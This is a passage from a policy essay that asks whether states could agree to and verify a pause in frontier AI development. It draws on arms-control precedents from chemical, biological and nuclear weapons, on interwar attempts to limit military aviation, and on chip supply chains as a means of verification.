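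Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### Other governments and the military exemption

Governments with less at stake in the AI race have promised more in writing. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.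 He cannot compel the United States and China, the two states that matter most, to take part, and Trump had told the General Assembly in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation.

Binding AI laws mostly exempt military uses. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in force, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. South Korea's AI law has a similar exemption. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and does not require its members to apply it to national security.

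The exemptions do not prove that these governments plan secret frontier programmes. Under the EU's treaties, each member state is responsible for its own national security, so the EU had limited power to regulate it. The word "exclusively" also narrows the European exemption, so a company that sells the same general-purpose model to the public and to an army must still follow the Act's rules for the public product.

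Military exemptions matter for the design of a pause because legislators usually start from existing laws. A pause that copied the European exemption would stop companies from training new models for sale but allow a defence ministry to train one for itself. That would make little practical difference in most of Europe for now, because no European ministry has the compute. In the United States or China, it could mean that the pause applied only to companies.

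### How much public statements reveal

Governments have reasons to take public positions they would not hold to in negotiation. A leader may publicly refuse a deal to get better terms, reassure the armed forces or please voters. A leader who wants to look responsible may exaggerate a willingness to cooperate. American officials, for example, kept negotiating with Anthropic after Trump had publicly dismissed its technology.

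General refusals are therefore weak evidence of what a government would accept, and specific demands are somewhat better evidence. The Chinese conditions on audits and joint testing suggest that Beijing wants rules that visibly bind American companies, and Chen's complaint suggests that it would also want access to chips as part of a deal. An offer would be an easy way to test Bessent's September remark, but neither government has publicly made one to the other.

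A first offer may be most likely to cover AI that builds its own successors. Amodei wants speed limits on it, Casar says the bill would ban it, and Gao, who opposes slowing down, would restrict systems that can change their own objectives. Gao might define such systems very narrowly, and Trump has endorsed none of these proposals. But such a limit would let both countries keep building other models, so their defence ministries would have less reason to refuse it than a full pause.

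## Dual-use technology and the record of arms control

Nearly all technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control deal restricts something with at least some civilian value. The dual-use nature of AI, which people often cite when they doubt that states could limit it, therefore cannot be the whole problem. It is more useful to ask which kinds of dual-use technology states have managed to limit, and whether AI resembles them.

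### Two ways in which technologies differ

Vaynman and Volpe's first dimension is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether armies and companies develop it separately, where they deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a military drone can look like a commercial one. Rivals have to inspect each other more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

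The other dimension is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It determines what an inspector will see besides the technology itself. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, whereas one in a drone factory may learn the weak points of many other weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies into 29 episodes, since some technologies changed over time.

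| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | 2 episodes, with agreements in both (such as long-range rockets after 1970) | 6 episodes, with agreements in 3 (nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons) |
| **Wide use** | 16 episodes, with agreements in all, though victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries | 5 episodes, with one agreement, which had no verification (biological weapons after 1953) |

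In what has been called the "dead zone" of arms control, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but those inspections would reveal more than the states can safely disclose.

A technology can become easier or harder to limit by treaty as it develops. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in 1972. Satellites became harder to limit. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and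 1989.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases themselves, and nobody seems to have tried to limit motor vehicles, one of the five technologies in the dead zone. They also score chemical weapons and modern biological weapons identically, as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, little used by armed forces and widely used in industry. Yet they put chemical weapons in the box where inspections can work and biological weapons in the dead zone. That sorting fits what happened, which makes the theory look more predictive than it is.

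Chemical weapons control is an encouraging precedent for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 subjects a huge civilian industry to inspections, under rules that protect trade secrets. In a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe write that American chemical companies joined partly because staying out could have cost them $600 million a year in lost markets. Inspectors have since confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, although Syria used chemical weapons after it joined.

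### What inspectors see besides the weapon

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals rarely limit their arms because inspections can reveal too much. Inspectors must see enough to reassure the rival, but not so much that the rival could use the information to win a war or an arms race. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

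In their model, a state that has promised not to arm can try to do so secretly at a cost *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and everyone then knows about it. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability *τ*. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than under punishment for cheating. *S* is what the deal saves the two sides together, and so the most the rival can offer for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state keeps its promise if

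[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward the state would lose, multiplied by the chance of exposure. The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. With invented values of 20% for *λ*, 1 for *k*, 20 for *S* and 50 for *G*, inspectors need at least a 31% chance of catching a failed attempt. If the weapon were twice as valuable, they would need at least a 94% chance. If any inspection with more than a 50% chance of catching a failed attempt would expose too many other secrets, the states could agree to limit the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one.

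Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even over a decisive weapon, because the rival would see cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This is less reassuring for an AI pause, because a state that had stopped training and let its research teams disperse would probably respond more slowly than one that had never stopped.

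Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to want access to that office, because it had also hidden the weapons work. But Iraq also had reason to resist, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and Washington was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

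Britain had a similar worry in the early 1930s. It resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The limits on battleships that the great powers agreed to in 1922 needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the construction.

These examples show that governments weighed the trade-off, but not that it was always what stopped them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that how to verify a deal matters only once both sides are willing to make one.

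### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, after officials concluded that such weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its bioweapons programme. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. Former insiders later said that many of them had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

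Outsiders learned of the programme through an accident and a defection. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American intelligence agencies could not prove otherwise. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, so it had taken the Soviet Union's rivals 17 years to confirm that the work had never stopped.

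Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that American drug companies lobbied against them for fear of losing trade secrets, and the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001. AI companies guard their methods at least as closely. The worst precedent for a pause is the Soviet Union, which hid a large biological weapons programme behind ordinary-looking civilian work for years while the United States honoured the ban.

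### The nuclear test moratorium

The closest precedent for an AI pause is probably the halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing by early November, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a permanent ban. They kept their existing bombs and could go on building more, much as states could keep running existing models during an AI pause. But their weapons designers badly wanted to test new warheads, so all three countries temporarily gave up something they valued.

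The halt lasted 34 months. On 1 September 1961, a day or two after announcing that it would resume testing, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in the atmosphere. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. This was not technically cheating, because President Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was also free to resume. But the Soviets had obviously prepared in secret. The United States detected the resumption immediately and tested underground within two weeks, but it did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

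The three countries also had to decide what counted as a test. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the US government considered permissible. Countries pausing AI development would similarly have to decide whether the pause covered giving an existing model a little more training.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. This fits Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, since the three states limited only the tests they could monitor from a distance.

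A temporary halt also needs terms for ending it, and treaties offer little guidance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly cover how a single state can leave.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognised five nuclear states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities.

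Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but did not mention any danger to their other defences.

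Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. These four are the only additions in more than half a century, and the total is far below the 15 to 25 countries that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have the bomb during the 1970s. The treaty helped keep the number low, but so did American protection, which made a bomb less necessary for countries such as West Germany and Japan.

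Nuclear inspectors detected cheating at sites they could enter but often missed sites nobody had told them about. In 1992 they found that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. But they missed Iraq's secret programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and a hidden enrichment plant in Iran, which an Iranian exile group exposed in 2002.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, many countries that could have built nuclear weapons agreed not to, including some that had seriously considered it. The five recognised nuclear states, however, kept their weapons and went on improving them. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for stopping an AI capability from spreading to more countries, but a poor one for a worldwide pause, which would demand the most from the countries already in the lead.

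### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. This was a sacrifice because many of the missiles were new and expensive, though both countries kept other missiles that could reach the same targets.

The missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so the two sides needed inspectors on the ground. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Under the narrower arrangement that Coe and Vaynman describe, each side monitored one of the other's missile factories. The Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted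 ones. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American officials said the tests began as early as 2008. Russia denied the charge, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. The treaty had been in force for 31 years, about 20 of them before the first reported violation.

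Violations were difficult to act on as well as to detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, charges that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the process. The delay between 2008 and 2019 fits that charge, though intelligence agencies may also have needed time to be sure. Such delays did limited harm when the weapon was another cruise missile, but they could be disastrous with AI if the length of tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every few months.

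According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, states have also abandoned the Open Skies and Conventional Forces in Europe treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. But bad relations alone do not rule out a new agreement. Egel and Vaynman found in War on the Rocks that states have reached arms control deals in tense periods as well as calm ones.

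### Where AI and cyber tools fall

Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the "dead zone" for arms control. To prove that it held no secret list of software flaws, a state would have to open its intelligence agencies' computers to a rival. States have had slightly more success with limits on behaviour. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

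Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and checking its use would mean exposing code and data that both companies and armies rely on. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build, though a rival would then learn of a violation only after the harm was done. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Bessent reported an understanding of this kind, on keeping people involved in military decisions made with AI. It would not restrict training.

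This may not settle the matter for a pause, partly because Vaynman and Volpe left out of their data any technology that only improves other weapons, such as electricity or microprocessors. They describe AI mainly as a technology of that sort, so their conclusion about AI extends the theory beyond the cases they tested.

The more important reason is that a pause would stop civilian and military training alike. Inspectors would not have to work out what a new model was for, because nobody would be allowed to train one. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been much easier to check than a ban on military vehicles, but it would have meant doing without cars and trucks.

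### Whether training clusters are easier to tell apart

A supporter of a pause could also reply that a large training cluster is much easier to recognise than the uses of the model it produces. Hickey (2024), who works at OpenAI, partly supports this in *The GPT Dilemma*, rating the distinguishability of AI's algorithms as very low, its data as low, and its compute as low to medium. Large clusters draw enormous amounts of power and give off heat that satellites and other sensors can detect. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, so governments can also trace where those chips can be made.

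It is easier to find a data centre than to learn what it is being used for. An American official made a similar point about nuclear plants in 1967, saying that intelligence agencies could often locate them but usually needed inspectors to learn what went on inside. A cluster that only trained models would resemble a nuclear plant, and states might accept inspectors there. But most large data centres also serve paying customers, including some armed forces.

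Governments could make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, much as the Soviet Union made its missiles easier to identify by moving them into silos. In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies require military AI to run on separate hardware and isolated networks. Inspectors could then check commercial clusters with less risk of exposing military secrets. A worldwide pause would still require checks on military clusters. Aarne and Petrie describe one possible method, using chips that report only whether a cluster is complying. They acknowledge that such chips provide no information about secret sites that do not use them.

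Secret sites are a serious concern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading checks. Hickey points out that adapting an existing model takes far less data than training a new one. Monitoring large clusters would therefore work much better against the largest training runs than against steady improvement of the models states already have.

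Even if inspectors could do all this, a pause would sacrifice more civilian benefits than any of the four agreements did. None of them required a country to give up a major civilian industry's next products, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty even included a promise to help its members with nuclear power.

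## The comparison with aircraft in war

Civilian and military aviation developed together, as civilian and military AI are doing now, and governments spent 35 years trying to limit military aviation. The argument from this comparison is that states would keep building AI if AI companies stopped, as states at war or afraid of war would have built aircraft if aircraft makers had stopped. The argument relies on a guess about history, since aircraft makers never stopped, and on the claim that AI resembles aircraft in whatever made states keep building them.

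Governments mostly tried to restrict bombing or the size of air forces. Only countries defeated in the First World War had to stop building aircraft altogether, so most of this history is indirect evidence about whether AI development could be paused.

### The ban on bombing from balloons

In 1899 the First Hague Peace Conference agreed on a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature" (*Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, in the ICRC's archive of the laws of war). The ban applied only to wars between states that had accepted it, and it lapsed if a state that had not accepted it joined the war. It did not restrict building aircraft. Count Zeppelin's first airship flew in 1900 and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane in 1903, both before the ban ran out in September 1905.

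Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, argues that the delegates accepted the ban because they gave up almost nothing by it. A free balloon went wherever the wind took it. When Austria sent balloons carrying bombs towards Venice in 1849, most accounts agree that the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. Russia had proposed a permanent ban, and Royse suspects that it wanted to stop others from using steerable airships, which it had tried and failed to build. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, got the term cut to five years, saying that the delegates had no experience of the weapons they were proposing to prohibit forever. The US government was also paying for experiments with a man-carrying aeroplane at the time.

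A second conference renewed the ban in 1907. Aircraft were much better by then, and fewer of the great powers accepted it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) records ratifications by Britain and the United States but has no entry for France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Russia. Advances in aviation had made them more hesitant, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons* (1907). The renewed ban was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force.

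Royse concluded from cases like this that no state in modern times had voluntarily accepted limits on an effective weapon when those limits would put it at a disadvantage. This is close to premise 3, that each major state would rather continue than risk falling behind. The balloon ban fits Royse's rule, but it also suggests that states agree on limits more easily before anyone knows who will gain from a weapon. Armed forces already know a good deal about what AI can do for them, though less about what models several generations ahead would do.

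### Building aircraft for the First World War

Private inventors did much of the early work on aircraft, sometimes after governments had turned them down. The French war ministry stopped funding Clément Ader after a disputed test flight in 1897, the British government would not help Hiram Maxim, and Zeppelin founded a company after the German government declined to pay for an airship. If the inventors had given up in 1900, governments might well have gone years without working on aircraft.

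By 1911 armies were interested in aircraft. That November, during its war with the Ottoman Empire in Libya, Italy became the first country to bomb from an aeroplane when Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti threw a few small bombs by hand. The Ottoman government protested about Italian bombing, but the renewed ban did not apply because Italy had never signed it and the Ottomans had signed but not ratified it.

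During the First World War, Britain's aircraft production rose from about 200 in the last five months of 1914 to more than 30,000 in 1918. Demand was so great that it is hard to believe the governments at war would have gone without aircraft if manufacturers had refused to supply them.

Britain provides the best evidence on whether states could have developed military aircraft without private firms, because it had a state design office, the Royal Aircraft Factory at Farnborough. The factory's B.E.2c of 1914 flew at about 72 miles an hour and its S.E.5a of 1917 at nearly 140, so a government office could keep improving its designs. But private contractors built most of these aircraft, and the S.E.5a relied on an engine designed by a private firm, Hispano-Suiza.

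The US Navy started building its own aircraft factory in Philadelphia in August 1917, and the first flying boat made there, designed by the private firm Curtiss, flew the following March. A state in a hurry could therefore produce a known aircraft within about eight months. Producing an existing design is more like running copies of an existing AI model than training a better one.

Money did not quickly make up for missing expertise, either. Congress voted $640 million for military aviation in July 1917. But the historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers, Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), writes that American airmen, except for naval crews in Curtiss flying boats, went into combat in aircraft designed, and almost all built, in Europe. The United States could rely on its allies' designs because aircraft makers in those countries had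 kept working. It would have had much less to copy if makers everywhere had stopped in 1914.

### The American patent pool

The American government also used its power over aircraft companies during the war. In the usual account, found in Archives West's *Manufacturers Aircraft Association records, 1843-1979*, a years-long patent dispute between the Wright and Curtiss companies held up production. According to the same source, the acting heads of the Navy and War departments, one of them Franklin D. Roosevelt, asked the government's aeronautics committee to study the problem. The committee proposed a patent pool, in which every member may use the others' inventions for a set fee.

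The companies resisted because they would get a royalty of about 1% instead of the 5% the Wright firm wanted. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a history of the dispute over the brothers' work, the committee promised larger orders to firms that joined and threatened to take away the patents of those that refused. The Wright and Curtiss firms agreed in June 1917 and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. The association that ran the pool formed on 24 July and soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a paper on its early politics.

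The patent hold-up may never have happened. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that patents posed no barrier in a market where the government was the main buyer, and that officials invented the story of a hold-up. In a post for Oxford University Press (2014), they note that the Wright company won its case against Curtiss but never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, also concludes that the litigation did not discourage production, and Crouch found little solid evidence of serious harm. If American makers lagged because the government had bought few aircraft, aviation depended heavily on state demand even before the war.

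On either account, the US government got rival companies to share their inventions cheaply within a few months. It was negotiating over inventions that already existed, with companies that wanted to sell aircraft. The pool is therefore good evidence that a government could make AI companies share their models or methods, but poor evidence about companies that had stopped because they thought the next model was dangerous.

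### The ban on German aircraft

Aviation came closest to a pause when the victors of the First World War restricted aircraft in Germany. The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, banned Germany from having a military air force. It also halted the manufacture of all aircraft there for six months, and the Allies extended the halt until May 1922. They then let Germany build commercial aircraft within technical limits. The Evening Post's newspaper report *German Aircraft* (March 1922) lists these as maximums for weight, dimensions, speed and engine power. The Allies would treat any aircraft that exceeded them as military and require its destruction, and a permanent commission would monitor compliance.

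German companies moved some of their work abroad. Dornier built flying boats in Italy, and Junkers opened a factory near Moscow. From 1925 to 1933 the German army secretly trained fighter pilots at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union. At home, airlines and gliding clubs gave young men flying experience. The French government never believed that the aircraft on German air routes were purely commercial. Royse considered it futile to try to separate commercial from military aircraft.

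This supports the argument that a determined state will find a way to continue. But the secret programme was small, and Lipetsk trained only about a hundred fighter pilots in eight years. Most of the growth came after Hitler took power in 1933, and Germany announced its air force in 1935. Other governments knew a good deal about the rearmament before then and did not stop it. So the ban delayed a large German air force by more than a decade, and it failed mainly because nobody enforced it.

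Germany could also build aircraft abroad, whereas a worldwide pause would leave AI developers no other country to work in. But such a pause would require governments to accept for themselves the kind of restriction that the Allies forced on a defeated Germany.

### The Washington Conference

In the winter of 1921–22 five powers met in Washington to limit their navies, and they asked a committee of experts whether they could limit aircraft too. The experts considered basing each country's share on its existing air force, but those forces differed too widely, with France having far more military aircraft than Britain. A cap on numbers alone would have encouraged countries to build bigger aircraft. The main objection, in Royse's account, was that commercial aviation supplied the factories, pilots and mechanics for war, and that a country could expand it as much as it liked. The Taranaki Daily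 News report *Air Forces* (1921) gives the same reason, that countries could easily convert their peacetime aeroplanes for war.

The experts concluded that limiting military aircraft was "not practicable at the present time", a narrower claim than that it was impossible. They thought limits would fail unless governments also strictly limited commercial aviation, and they would not recommend holding back a new means of transport. A worldwide AI pause would hold back civilian development too, which the experts rejected in the case of aviation.

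The same conference did limit battleships. New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), reported in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the United States agreed to destroy or disarm 30 large warships, including 15 still under construction on which it had already spent $332 million. The five powers also limited aircraft carriers. Salmond regretted that the treaty restricted battleships but not aircraft, which he considered "the most formidable enemy" a battleship might face.

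This looks like an exception to Royse's rule, since battleships were still the main measure of naval power. But in a 1921 test, American airmen had sunk a captured German battleship with bombs, and some senators already considered such ships obsolete. The powers also wanted to save money, which Salmond calls the treaty's main purpose. Cost could also matter for AI, but AI companies expect to earn back what they spend on training, whereas battleships brought in no income.

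Fear of surprise attack grew even between friendly countries such as Britain and France. French factories reportedly made 3,300 aircraft in 1922 and British factories 200. In 1923 Britain began a programme to build up 52 squadrons for home defence, enough to protect it from the strongest air force within range. The ability of French bombers to reach London was reason enough, even if British ministers did not think France was planning an attack.

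### The plans of 1932 to 1934

Fear of bombing made governments want air forces, but it also made some people want to abolish them. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (Zaidi, 2021) is a history of plans to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. It describes how supporters of these plans saw aircraft as the one weapon that could let an international organisation enforce arms control.

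The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, discussed several plans to restrict bombers. France proposed putting civil aviation under international control and reserving heavy bombers for the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. President Hoover wanted to abolish bombers altogether. A League paper held by the National Library of Scotland suggests combining international airlines with a size limit on aircraft that remained under national control, so that no country could turn a large airliner into a bomber. Some proposals for AI similarly set limits based on how much compute a training run uses.

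In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a leading member of the British government, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". According to *World police for world peace* (2009), Baldwin spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and controlling civil aviation internationally. In 1933 Britain proposed a limit of 500 military aircraft for each of the largest powers while work continued on abolishing them all. But Britain wanted to keep the right to bomb for "police purposes" in outlying regions, meaning its colonies and other territories it controlled.

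The plans failed because France wanted guarantees of its security before it would disarm, Germany demanded equal treatment, and several countries did not want to hand over their airlines. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks had effectively ended by mid-1934. The conference also failed to limit armies, so the problems of aviation are difficult to separate from the wider breakdown.

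Commercial rivalry complicated later plans for international control. During the Second World War, Zaidi writes, British supporters also hoped such control would protect British aviation from American competition, while most of their American counterparts favoured minimal regulation. Chinese critics suspect a similar commercial motive in the American companies that now want to slow AI down, and such suspicion can be justified even when the danger is real.

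The fear of bombers turned out to be exaggerated. By 1940 radar and fast fighters meant that bombers attacking by day took heavy losses, though cities still suffered terribly. But in 1932 nobody could count on such a defence, and governments deciding on AI now are no better able to predict how attack and defence will compare in eight years.

### Where AI resembles aircraft and where it differs

| | Military aircraft, 1899–1939 | AI in 2026 |
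|---|---|---|
| **Conversion to war** | Airliners, factories and pilots could serve an air force | The same model can do office work and find flaws in a rival's software |
| **Fear of surprise** | A bomber could reach a capital within hours | A rival could train a better model in secret |
| **State power over firms** | Orders, subsidies and threats to patents | Contracts, export controls and emergency powers |
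| **Supply** | Many countries could make aircraft | Very few companies can make the most advanced chips |
| **Danger to the owner** | Mainly to crews and people below | Possibly to the whole country, if AI escapes control |
| **Copying** | Each aircraft took materials and labour | A copied file gives the same model |
| **Money** | Largely government orders and subsidies after about 1910 | Mostly investors and private customers |

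AI shares the features in the first three rows, which help explain why states kept building aircraft. These shared features support premises 1 and 3, and the claim that governments would resist a company pause.

AI is easier to limit than aviation was because the supply of advanced chips is concentrated. Aviation had bottlenecks too, but countries soon overcame them. Before 1914 Britain bought nearly all its magnetos, which produce the spark in a petrol engine, from the German company Bosch. When war cut off the supply, British firms learned to make them in quantity. Advanced chips are far harder to replace. A state with a large stock of chips could still continue developing AI for some time, so the bottleneck would help most in a long pause.

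The possible danger to the owner matters most for premise 3. An air force that built a better bomber could expect its own country to be safer, at least until rivals caught up, but a state that trains a more capable model might lose control of it. Royse's rule allows for this, since he thought states had been able to ban poison partly because it endangered the army that used it. By the same reasoning, governments might limit AI out of self-interest if they became convinced that it threatened them too. So far, most of their public statements show more fear of falling behind than of AI itself.

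Because AI models are easy to copy, a state can keep or steal existing ones. But a state that relies on copying gets no new models once the leaders stop, much as the United States would have lacked European designs in 1917 if Europe had stopped developing aircraft.

The biggest problem for the claim that states would simply take over is that private money funds most AI development. By 1914 governments were already paying for much of the world's aircraft development, so continuing would have meant redirecting work they largely funded. A government whose AI companies stopped would have to replace those companies' work, and how long that would take cannot be estimated from the history of aircraft.

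The aircraft case shows that fear can drive countries to arm even against a friend, and that civilian industry can defeat a limit on weapons. Both are worth looking for in the case of AI. But the aircraft case cannot show how likely states are to reject an AI pause, because it is only one case and people often choose it to support a conclusion they have already reached. Someone who started with the limits on poison or battleships would reach a more hopeful conclusion.

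### Testing AI as regulators test aircraft

Amodei instead uses aircraft as an example of how to regulate AI. In his essay on AI policy, published before the calls for pacing, he proposed regulating frontier models the way the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. They would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

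Comparing AI with airliners treats a model as a product that might kill its users or bystanders, while comparing it with military aircraft treats it as a weapon that a rival might get first. Airliners became much safer over the same decades in which bombers became more destructive, so good safety rules are compatible with an arms race.

Amodei's proposal controls release, so it would not pause development. A manufacturer can build and fly a prototype before the FAA certifies it for passengers, and an AI company could train and study a model before it passes the tests. Regulators have made flying safe largely by investigating crashes and changing the rules afterwards. That could work for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but it is a poor way to learn about a disaster that a country might not survive. Amodei accepts that the comparison may soon stop fitting. He writes that the most powerful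 systems may come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and would then need stricter rules.

Aviation regulators also leave military aircraft mostly to the armed forces, which approve their own. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, excludes aircraft used in military, customs and police services. That exclusion made it easier for rivals to share safety rules. After the Soviet Union joined in 1970, it and the United States followed common standards for airliners while both continued to build bombers.

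## Whether a pause could be verified, and how long it would hold

Premise 4 is that no state could be sure in time that its rivals had stopped. Whether it is true depends on how well states could check on one another and how long they would have to act once a check revealed a breakout.

Even a small voluntary delay is hard to check from outside. When Anthropic postponed training its next model, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that outsiders had not seen the original start date and would not see the new one. The writer still believed that some delay had occurred, because Anthropic had also reported one to investors in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A rival government would want much better evidence than this disclosure.

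### Following the chips

Most verification proposals start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones and few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how narrow the supply chain is. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC makes about 90% of their processors, mostly with a process that probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory the chips need, and every maker of the most advanced chips depends on ASML's machines. Inspectors could therefore watch a fairly small number of factories and follow each new chip to its data centre. They would also need access to Chinese factories, since China is building its own supply chain.

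Export controls can deny chips to states that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking machines more tightly than chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a state long after that state left the agreement. But export controls only limit how many chips a rival gets, and don't show how the rival uses them.

Inspectors would also have to find the chips that already exist. They could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes chips whose location can be checked remotely. Each chip responds to signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly how far it is from each server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could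 make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### Telling training from permitted use

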